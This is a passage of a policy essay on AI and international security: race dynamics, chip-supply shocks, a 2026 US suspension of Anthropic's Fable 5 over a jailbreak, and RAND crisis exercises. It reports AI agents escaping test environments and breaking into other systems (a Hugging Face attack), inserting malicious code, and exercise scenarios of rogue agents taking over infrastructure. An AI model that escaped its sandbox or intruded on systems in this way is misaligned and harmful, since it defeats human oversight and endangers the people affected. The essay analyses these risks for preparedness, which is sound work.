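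The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited because the first bombs were few and did not help design better ones, whereas advanced AI might do both the research and the fighting. Still, according to an OpenAI paper on international security, general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons. On that view, a country needs years of successful adoption much more than a few months' lead in the laboratory.

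RAND (2026) divides AI competition into five races, including those to develop AGI, use AI in the armed forces and adopt it across the economy. A country could win the AGI race and lose the others. RAND also subtracts the harm done by accidents and misuse from the benefits, so a government that won by neglecting safety might gain little.

If each of the four conditions had an even chance of being met, and they were independent, the chance of lasting dominance would be about 6%. That is far below the 40% that would justify war in the example above and slightly below the 8% that would justify the cheapest sabotage. The true figure could be higher, because the conditions probably aren't independent. A leader whose research kept accelerating would also find it easier to build weapons and protect itself. But Washington and Beijing both behave as if a lead matters, so they may race even if the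 true figure is low.

### When a crisis cuts the supply of AI

A war, blockade or export rule can cut off supplies of chips or energy. AI companies then ration their computing power, and customers who rent AI lose some of their access. Those customers may include ministries and banks that need AI for cyber-defence during the same crisis.

AI companies have little spare computing capacity even in calm times. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, notes that in March 2026 Anthropic tightened peak-hour limits for paying users. By May it had agreed to rent computing capacity from its competitor xAI for $1.25 billion a month.

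The supply of chips is most vulnerable in Taiwan. In 2019 the island had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips, according to a 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. Taiwan's main chipmaker, TSMC, has since opened a factory in Arizona, but it still introduces its newest production methods in Taiwan.

A blockade of Taiwan would affect AI gradually, because data centres could go on using the chips they already had. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, a six-month halt in supply would leave it about 29% smaller than it would otherwise have been, and a year's halt would leave it 50% smaller. A data centre that lost power in an energy cut, however, would stop at once unless it had generators.

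American chip controls may weaken one of China's reasons to leave Taiwan alone. If China can't buy the best chips, it loses less when Taiwan's chip factories stop. If its government feared falling behind in AI, it might even welcome a halt that hurt American companies more than Chinese ones. China would still suffer badly, since its manufacturers need Taiwan's ordinary chips and a war would disrupt most of its trade.

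Wars far from Taiwan can also affect its chip production. Iran blockaded the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, and the US Energy Information Administration estimates that about a fifth of the world's trade in liquefied natural gas passed through the strait in 2024. Taiwan generates more than two-fifths of its electricity from gas, nearly all of it imported, and Qatar is one of its main suppliers. Qatar also produces roughly a third of the world's helium, which chipmakers use for cooling. Taiwan can buy gas elsewhere and ration other users before its chip factories, so such a blockade would probably raise prices at first rather than halt chip production. A longer blockade, or a second crisis nearer Taiwan, would be more serious.

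Governments can also restrict supply through regulation. Shamir recalls that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have given western European countries easier access to advanced chips than much of eastern Europe. The Trump administration dropped the rule in 2025, but a year later it restricted access to AI models.

### The June 2026 suspension

Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already bad when the company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, LBC reported in *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. In March the Pentagon moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

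The US government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to get permission before giving any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press reported that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality.

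Amazon found the jailbreak that worried officials, according to a CNN report cited in NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and accused the company of being unwilling to address the government's concerns. If officials believed that attackers could unlock a model as good at hacking as Mythos, and that Anthropic would not fix the problem, cutting off access immediately was a reasonable choice.

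Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that applying this standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the government's concern is hard to reconcile with the lack of controls on that model. A ban by nationality is also an odd response to a jailbreak, because American criminals can use jailbreaks too. Shamir thinks it plausible that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls because they were available.

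On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. Tech Policy Press reported that their foreign employees could use it too, under an exemption for "deemed exports". In American law, a deemed export is the transfer of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Whether using an AI model counts as receiving controlled technology is still debated.

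The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 19 days after the order. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports the terms from a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, under which Anthropic had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models. Neither side explained what had changed technically, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the original flaw was. OpenAI meanwhile limited the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved, and said such oversight should not become the long-term norm.

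### What allies learned about dependence

The practical damage to Europe was small, with cyber-defence the main exception. Shamir, writing during the suspension, correctly expected the government to restore access and pointed out that other models could do most of the same work. European administrations had also not yet built American AI deeply into their services. In cyber-defence, however, the EU had already waited about two months longer than a group of American organisations for access to the first Mythos model, and attackers could use the time that European defenders lost.

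The political effect was much greater because allies saw how quickly Washington could cut them off. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, likened the shutdown to the blockade of Hormuz. Both cases involve a supply that many countries need and one government can stop, though the comparison exaggerates the harm. *Dependence Day?* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body in Paris, describes the suspension as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal.

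Europe cannot replace American AI soon. The United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI figures that Nolan cites. Negele and colleagues put Europe's share at 5% and estimate that European companies are six to twelve months behind the frontier. Nine days before the order, the European Commission had proposed measures that aim for €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, AI and software. The Commission had not settled how to pay for them, and the measures would require only about 10% of cloud contracts to meet a strong standard of European control.

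One way to reduce the dependence is to use smaller models that need less computing. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, favours this and doubts that a few percentage points of performance justify an all-out race. Smaller models would suit most public services but probably not cyber-defence, where a slightly better attacker may find flaws that the defender missed. Shamir also proposes hosting more American AI in Europe, so that the companies would have more to lose from a cut-off. A reader commented on his article that American law binds the companies wherever their computers are. That is correct, but a company with a large European business would lobby harder against a cut-off.

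Middle powers also have leverage through the chip supply chain, which runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues treat allied cooperation on chips as a condition of the scenario that favours the United States, because Washington does not control the whole chain. An order that makes allies doubt American AI could therefore weaken the controls that protect the American lead. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab similarly told Nolan that acting alone may increase American leverage now but encourage allies to turn elsewhere later.

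The government may not have weighed that cost before it acted. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Skipping the review saved time, but it also left the State Department without a formal chance to say how the British or French government would react.

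### An intruder that nobody sent

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, hackers broke into unclassified American military computers in an episode known as Solar Sunrise. Some of the traffic came through the United Arab Emirates, and some officials suspected Iraq. The hackers were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had helped them. The government did not retaliate before it identified them, but the episode shows how an unrelated intrusion can look like an act of war when tensions are high.

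An autonomous AI agent could cause the same confusion without any human intending harm. It might escape its test environment and break into another country's systems, using rented computers in several countries. The victim would see a fast, skilful attack with no ransom demand, and the agent's operator might not know about it. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 began with such an escape, and Anthropic may have taken months to disclose some of its own models' intrusions. A government that had to decide the same night whether to retaliate could not use an explanation that arrived months later.

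The mistake can be hard to avoid even for careful analysts. Suppose that in an ordinary week there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a rival attacks a particular port's computers, and the same chance that a stray AI agent does. If the port is attacked and the evidence fits both explanations equally well, the two are equally likely to be responsible. If a naval stand-off raises the chance of a rival attack to 1 in 50 while the chance of an attack by a stray agent stays the same, the probability that the rival is responsible rises to about 95%.

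Now suppose companies run ten times as many agents, and the chance of a stray intrusion rises to 1 in 100. The probability that the rival is responsible falls to 67%. Analysts who had not followed the spread of agents would still say 95%, and a president might accept that as near-certainty.

Developers could make attribution easier than it was in 1998 by keeping detailed logs of what their agents do. But the logs would help only if someone asked the right company and it answered honestly and quickly. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 would help only if the government being contacted knew what its own companies' agents were doing.

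### Two crises, one set of officials

In the autumn of 1956, Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary while Britain, France and Israel were at war with Egypt over the Suez Canal. President Eisenhower was days from an election, and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, went into hospital on 3 November, the day before the main Soviet assault. Dulles's deputy and an exhausted staff had to handle both crises at once. Divided attention probably did not decide the outcome in Hungary, because the United States had few good options there.

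A combined AI shock could put similar pressure on a much smaller group. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department unit that sent Anthropic's letter, also administers the chip controls. Lutnick and other officials spent days in talks over Fable 5. If China had begun a blockade of Taiwan in the same two weeks, the bureau would have had to decide which chips American companies could still export, and to whom, while its lawyers argued with Anthropic about a jailbreak. If each crisis had required ten hours a day from the same five people, they would have had to leave some decisions unmade.

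Delay in handling one crisis can make the other worse. Officials busy with a blockade may take a week to ask an AI company about a suspicious intrusion, and in that week the navy may conclude that the enemy was responsible for it.

### What this does to the odds

Suppose a major AI shock and a major geopolitical shock each have a 10% chance of happening in any year. If they are independent, both happen in 10% × 10%, or 1%, of years. If an AI shock raises the chance of a geopolitical shock in the same year to 40%, both happen in 10% × 40%, or 4%, of years. Over ten years, the chance of at least one year with both rises from about 10% to 34%.

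The overall chance of the second shock can still be 10% if it is less likely in years without the first. A technology ministry and a foreign ministry would then each report a 10% risk whether or not the shocks were linked. Both estimates would be correct, but officials could not tell from them that a double crisis had become four times as likely.

The comparison by year also understates the difference. If each crisis lasts a month and the dates are independent, two crises in the same year overlap about 16% of the time, so they overlap in roughly 0.16% of years. If the first crisis triggers the second within weeks, they overlap in more than 3% of years, about 20 times as often.

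A double crisis also does more damage than two single ones if it exhausts the same officials. Suppose that either shock alone causes a loss of 10 and both together cause a loss of 50. If the shocks are independent, exactly one happens in 18% of years, and double crises account for about 22% of the expected loss. If they are linked, exactly one happens in 12% of years, and double crises account for over 60%. In the linked case, a government with good but separate plans for the two shocks would have prepared for less than half of its expected loss.

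The 40% is an assumption, and there are too few cases to estimate the real figure. But even an increase from 10% to 20% would double the number of years with both shocks, and the easiest remedies don't depend on the exact figure. When governments write an AI plan, they can ask who would carry it out if the China specialists were busy, and whether it would still work if chips or rented models became unavailable. When they plan for Taiwan, they can ask how officials would find out whether an intrusion came from Beijing or from a test in California. Negele and colleagues, who want the Commission to order a European preparedness report, find that the EU's AI strategies lack this kind of integration. The June order had the same weakness, since one American department issued it without a review by the others.

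## What crisis exercises with officials have found

Governments have little experience of combined shocks, so researchers study how officials might respond by running tabletop exercises, in which participants play decision-makers and talk through a simulated crisis. Participants have usually wanted to know who was behind an attack, what the AI involved could actually do and which plan they were supposed to follow, and nobody could tell them. The exercises are good at exposing these gaps, but they are much weaker evidence of what real officials would decide.

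### How a "Day After AGI" exercise runs

RAND has run most of the published exercises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The exercise lasts two hours, and players don't need to prepare.

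1. An expert briefs the players on a crisis, using invented intelligence reports and public information, and answers their questions.
2. The players discuss their aims, consider courses of action that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, and agree what to recommend to the president.
3. A second briefing moves the story forward, usually for the worse, and the players make new recommendations.
4. The facilitator asks them how their first recommendations look now. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

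The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. Players represent the interests of their assigned office but don't have to imitate the person who holds it. Notetakers record what the players try to find out, which capabilities they wish they had, and which "playbooks" (response plans written in advance) they lack. The players commit themselves before they have all the facts, so the second briefing can show them how much they relied on a guess.

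By October 2025 RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, with more than 1,400 player hours, according to RAND researcher Girven. At two hours a run, that is 13 or 14 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, a web page from August 2026, puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. RAND has begun to pool results from different scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 games, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* draws on 17.

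### Robot Insurgency: an attack of unknown origin

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. It has spread through self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and other countries report similar attacks. The players don't know who is responsible.

In all four runs, which began in spring 2025, the players' recommendations depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the cause was an AI agent that nobody controlled, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks, which the United States could hardly ask for while mobilising against China.

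The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening cyber-defences around critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they didn't know which machines were most at risk, or whether the government could get them switched off. Private companies own most of these machines and may have imported many of them, so officials would need help from manufacturers abroad.

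A week later in the story, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories. Every group wanted to fight back, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. These weapons disable electronics and would probably damage much of what the government was trying to save. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks that officials needed to coordinate a response. The two groups that discussed the public's role disagreed about whether to encourage people to destroy suspect machines.

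All four groups also wanted a back channel to China that officials had set up and used before the crisis. The US and Chinese governments announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. This suggests that the players' request was realistic, though it doesn't show that the exercises influenced the decision.

### Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise: a rival pulls ahead

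Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report on six runs of an exercise about a race to AGI. In the scenario, American intelligence learns that the Chinese Communist Party plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has already passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

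Players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, and that depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedure. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Players also proposed helping American developers with investment, looser energy regulation and access to government data, some of it classified.

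The players wanted someone to check the technical claims first. This was sensible because a company that wants public money has a reason to call its model AGI. But testing the model would not show whether a lead would last, and a committee can't work that out in two hours.

*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article from March 2026, describes a scenario called Cyber Surprise that six groups played during 2025. American intelligence discovers that China has already built LING MAO, an AI system that can find and repair flaws in software. As China fixes its networks, American spies lose access they have had for years. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American factories, banks and telecommunications, as well as Taiwan, where a major typhoon is approaching. The evidence points to Beijing but doesn't rule out a third party or an AI system that has escaped its operators' control.

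Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". They feared that the balance of power was about to shift permanently. In theories of preventive war, this fear makes striking early attractive. But these players had little reliable information about LING MAO, or about how close American models were to matching it.

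In this scenario, the first sign of China's breakthrough is that its networks become harder to attack. Americans who were relying on weaknesses in those networks could see even better defence as a threat. Chinese officials might have seen a similar threat in April 2026, when Anthropic and its partners began using Claude Mythos to repair American software. If those officials reasoned as RAND's players did, they would have felt some pressure to use any access they had to American networks before they lost it. Governments that start a large programme of software repairs should therefore consider how a rival will see it, but they should still make the repairs.

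RAND has since built another game, Breakwater, to study when the United States or China might attack the other's AI programme. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) offers only initial observations and hypotheses from early plays.

### Viral Uplift: a pandemic from an AI-designed virus

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

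The players' advice depended on whether they thought AI had increased an existing danger or changed it completely. They had to decide whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted to monitor the spread of the weapons and expand intelligence and counterintelligence. The study's playbooks suggest ways to use these capabilities.

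Biological surveillance would also help against natural pandemics, so it would be worth having even if AI never helped anyone design a virus. Limits on what models may tell users about biology would be worth much less in that case. Shenk and colleagues' players could agree on surveillance without agreeing about AI, which may be why it came first.

### Unrest, unemployment and a war abroad

A combined shock could also begin with domestic anger about AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven runs of a game in which China uses online campaigns to exploit Americans' grievances about AI safety and lost jobs, and the campaigns escalate to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign interference quickly enough to respond. State and local officials might face the trouble first, without clear communication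 from federal agencies. Players also thought hostile messages would succeed because their audience already distrusted the government and AI companies. That is plausible, but a game played by former officials, academics and law students can't show how the American public would react to such a campaign.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* pools 26 games about economic disruption. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could eliminate jobs faster than retraining and unemployment schemes could respond. They also expected income tax revenue to fall as demand for public spending rose. Adopting AI quickly to keep up with China could increase instability at home, while slowing down could reduce the United States' economic and political power, and the players found no good way to avoid both risks. RAND recommends emergency spending measures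 that legislators approve beforehand and take effect when job losses pass a set level. It also recommends real-time monitoring of the labour market, because such a trigger would need timely data on job losses.

RAND's *Inverted Rook* (2026) describes a game that tests how American authorities would handle two crises at once, though it is not specifically about AI. In one version, the United States fights China over Taiwan while attacks disrupt banks, ports and the electricity grid at home. Emergency systems are mostly suited to short natural disasters in one region, when unaffected states can send help. In a long national crisis, each state may keep its staff and equipment for itself. The shortage of people and equipment would then extend well beyond a few officials in Washington.

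### Exercises in Europe and Canada

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers facing a problem with a company that their own government had supported. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

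In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a frontier model whose developer has public funding, for large-scale cyberattacks. Ministers have some influence over the developer, but acting against it would mean admitting their own failure and harming a company they consider strategically important. They also have no reliable way to check the developer's account of the risks. In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Restricting FlowGPT would now achieve little because criminals could switch models. Ministers have no similar influence over the new developer.

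The same issues dominated all three exercises. Officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and concluded that governments should agree beforehand on when to treat an AI incident as one. Their agencies had not assessed how exposed important systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so they couldn't decide which to protect first. Officials found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than general warnings or silence. They also thought governments could use public funding and purchasing to get more information from developers. Requirements to share information would be easy to include in new contracts but difficult to add after a crisis had started.

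Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, took part in a different kind of exercise on 26 March 2025. It hosted a day-long workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed five possible versions of AI in 2030, instead of role-playing a crisis hour by hour. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe the possibilities:

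- AI is barely more capable than today.
- AI is advanced but falls short of AGI, and society depends on it in dangerous ways.
- Two or more actors each control a superintelligent system.
- A single actor controls one.
- Nobody can control one.

The report's main conclusion is that governments must prepare for the full range of possibilities, including the arrival of AGI or superintelligence within five years. It also recommends preventing anyone from developing AGI until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable, which goes much further than buying better cyber-defences. The report doesn't necessarily reflect every participant's views, so the Canadian officials may not have endorsed this recommendation. For countries without frontier AI developers, its most practical suggestion is to lay the groundwork for international agreements that the United States and China could join later.

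The American players were preoccupied with China and the Europeans with a company their governments had funded, while the Canadian report focused on agreements between states. These concerns fit the countries' positions. But the organisers also set different problems, so the results can't show that officials in Berlin think differently from officials in Washington. Running the FlowGPT scenario in Washington and Cyber Surprise in Berlin would test this better.

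### Older games and common findings

Similar patterns appeared in Intelligence Rising, an AI race game that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge helped to develop from 2018. Players represent governments such as the United States and China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024.

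Governments in these games usually made policy slowly, and reacted to the previous generation of AI while companies worked on the next. Companies stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Players often stole AI models or research secrets. Cooperation was difficult and usually required top leaders to intervene, and players often deceived each other even after they had agreed to slow down. In many games, the side losing the race used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, so the idea that there will be a single winner, which motivates much of the racing, may be mistaken.

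The evidence consists of the recollections of the game's three lead facilitators, gathered by an independent interviewer. The facilitators also designed the game to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risks and to simulate a race, so it is unsurprising that the players raced. The slowness of governments and the difficulty of keeping agreements are more informative.

Exercises run by different organisers found that governments know too little about frontier AI, depend on companies for information and struggle to arrange international cooperation during a crisis. The RAND studies should not count as separate confirmations, because they share a method and several authors. However, the testing arrangements that the United States, Britain and the EU use in practice provide independent evidence that governments depend on companies.

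### How much the exercises prove

A few runs can't show how most groups would behave. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted a back channel to China, but even if only 47% of similar groups would want one, four chosen at random would all want it about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The result is therefore weak evidence that even half of all groups would agree. With ten unanimous groups, the 47% would rise to 74%. Counting individual players instead of groups would exaggerate the evidence, because people in the same room influence each other.

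The groups were not random either. Smith and colleagues describe how RAND invited officials whose offices dealt with AI, added agencies that AGI might affect, and approached policymakers who had already shown an interest. It also followed recommendations from invitees and its own experts. People who think AGI is a distraction were probably less likely to receive an invitation or accept one. Many players were not officials at all:

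| Robot Insurgency run | Current or former US officials | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government, and 11 of those 17 were in the same run. The European exercises are better evidence about officials because all their players were officials.

The designers also decide much of the result when they write the scenario. RAND's players always face a serious danger, so a player who recommends emergency action never learns that it was a false alarm. RAND also asks players which capabilities and plans they would like, without making them pay for any of it. Their answers therefore can't show whether a new surveillance network is worth more than the same money spent on hospitals.

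Other games make players choose between defences. On 21 July 2026, members of two US House committees played the United States in a simulated Taiwan crisis against an AI agent playing China. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and AI logistics software. A side won a target if it placed at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The committee members spread their defences widely. The agent disrupted West Coast ports for roughly three to five days, then attacked logistics companies and finally the data that officials would use to plan shipments.

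CSIS concludes that an attacker can adapt to each defensive choice, but the rules of its exercise guaranteed some of this adaptation. If each side has 30 tokens and the defender puts three on every target, an attacker who can see this can put six on each of five targets and win all five. Real attackers also look for weak points, but they don't usually know exactly how much their victim has spent on each defence.

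The agent's aggression may also have come from its instructions. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, published in War on the Rocks, describes a game in which AI players took the roles of two nuclear-armed rivals. The players avoided war in the first two versions of the game but used nuclear weapons in a third, after the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers ran each version only a few times, so the cause remains uncertain. CSIS's scenario also gave Beijing a goal, to move against Taiwan while delaying the American response, so the exercise can't show how likely China is to choose that goal.

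An article in War on the Rocks found that wargames normally have few runs and uncontrolled variables, and that even games described as analytic mostly lack adequate comparison runs. RAND made small changes to its Robot Insurgency exercise between runs, so differences between groups could come from either the players or the script changes. Smith and colleagues proposed repeating the scenario with players who can identify the attacker quickly. If those groups made better recommendations than groups without that ability, that would be some evidence of the value of faster attribution.

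These studies also do not show that taking part in an exercise improves officials' later decisions. On 7–9 May 2026, Sunnylands, a retreat in California, hosted a "cyber surprise" exercise with RAND for senior security officials from six federal agencies, congressional staff and leaders from AI companies. To find out whether the exercise helped, researchers would have to compare the participants' later decisions with those of similar officials who did not take part. A government could run such a comparison cheaply by choosing at random which half of a group of new officials plays first, then testing everyone on an unfamiliar crisis and counting how many in each half ask who could verify the evidence.

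A single exercise can still reveal a gap in a government's preparedness. If experienced officials can't say who would shut down a fleet of delivery robots, the government can fix that problem without knowing how other groups would have behaved.

### The exercises and the Fable 5 order

The European officials had no threshold for a crisis, so they spent time debating whether they faced one. The American order against Claude Fable 5 suggests that lacking a threshold doesn't always cause delay. The US government had no public threshold for a dangerous jailbreak in June 2026, yet it cut off foreign access within three days of the model's release.

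The lack of an agreed standard may instead have made the decision less consistent, since the government put no similar controls on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could do the same. With a standard, officials could have tested both models and explained any difference in treatment. The European recommendation still makes sense, though more for making decisions fair and predictable than for making them fast.

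The order also shows a weakness in the RAND format, in which every important department takes part and hears the same briefing. In June, the Commerce Department issued the order without a review by other agencies. An exercise would be closer to what happened if one player could act before the committee meets and the others then had to deal with the angry allies.

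## How to plan when experts disagree about where AI is going

The players in RAND's exercises gave different advice depending on how soon they expected AGI and what they thought it would do. Governments can't wait for experts to agree on these questions, because data centres and teams of trained evaluators take years to build. In 2025 and 2026, most serious proposals started from one of four positions: plan for the fastest plausible progress, build general resilience, stay ahead of rivals, or slow frontier AI development.

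### Planning for the fast case

Chorev and Predd (2025) point out in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that presidents rarely choose their crises. The attacks of 11 September 2001 ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of stable relations with Moscow. Policymakers could see many of the underlying trends but had mostly failed to plan for the most difficult form they might take. Chorev and Predd think AI could cause a comparable upheaval this decade, perhaps within the current presidential term.

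The paper does not claim to know how AI will develop. Its argument needs only two premises: that a fast and disruptive future is plausible, and that being unprepared for it would be much worse than preparing for something that never happens. It mostly calls for the government to think through hard choices in advance and take practical steps now.

The main difficulty is knowing where to stop, because a planner can always imagine something worse. After the September 11 attacks, the Bush administration assumed the worst about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction and invaded in 2003, but Iraq turned out to have none. Negele and colleagues, who consider AGI plausible in the 2030s, warn that premature investments could be very costly. The argument for planning for the fast case is therefore convincing for cheap preparations, but much less so for expensive ones that a government can't reverse.

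### Building general resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive slowly and recommend resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Of their four groups of resilience policies, three would help however AI develops: protecting democratic foundations such as a free press, building technical expertise in government, and setting up defences such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth group includes promoting open models and having several regulators instead of one. These policies would help if they are right that AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor still recommend them, though cautiously, and want governments to be ready to change course.

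They oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can get powerful AI, because it relies on a single barrier that could fail all at once. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which they published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, returns to the subject with an example from the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Governments and companies responded by improving software, patching it faster and paying people to report flaws, not by restricting access to computers. Similarly, a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can stop an attacker whether or not he has used AI.

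Narayanan and Kapoor were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees that AI will change the labour market slowly but thinks its dangers are different. He would let governments stop companies from selling some products, because even developers don't know what abilities a new model will have. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves raise the more serious problem that resilience needs legislators, agencies, hospitals and power companies to act together, and the US government has done little about it so far. They also believe open models are only months behind the frontier. If so, hospitals have only months to prepare for each new kind of attack, and few can replace old software that quickly.

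*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also recommends resilience, but assumes that advanced AI will bring large benefits. Jackson expects frequent AI accidents because, as the sociologist Charles Perrow argued, complex and tightly linked systems fail in ways nobody foresees. A country that gets advanced AI late could still overtake the leader if it loses less to accidents.

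In an invented example, the leader gains 10 points a year from AI and loses 4 to accidents. A more resilient rival starts two years later, gains 8 a year and loses 1. The rival's net gain is 7 points a year and the leader's is 6, so the rival would need 12 years to catch up. It could do so only if the leader failed to turn its advantage into lasting dominance in the meantime.

### Staying ahead of rivals

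The Trump administration is the most powerful supporter of putting the race with China first. In a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Upadhyaya (2026) argues that the economic, military and geopolitical incentives to develop AI are too strong for anyone to stop it (*AI: Why We Can't Stop (but Must Steer)*). A critic of Narayanan and Kapoor says in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. The case for putting the race first has three premises: rivals will continue whatever the United States does, a lead makes a country safer, and the lead lasts long enough to matter. The third is doubtful, because a lead of months becomes lasting only if several conditions hold.

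Officials in Beijing can make the same argument. If each government speeds up because it expects the other to, the belief that a rival won't stop becomes partly self-fulfilling. Supporters of the argument can rightly reply that one side slowing down alone would not fix this, but that is a reason to seek an agreement both sides can check, as well as a reason to race.

This position also offers little to countries that are already behind. Their equivalent is to secure access to other countries' models or profit from using them. Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament in September 2026, "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions*). She argued that Europe could still get the most value from it.

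### Slowing the frontier

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group, which also wrote *AI 2027*, recommends this delay but does not predict it. Von der Leyen backed a slower pace in the same September speech. According to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026), she was worried about models that help build better versions of themselves, and cited AI agents that had escaped their test environments or inserted malicious code. She said the heads of the most advanced companies had also told the EU it was time to slow down. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and ban superintelligence.

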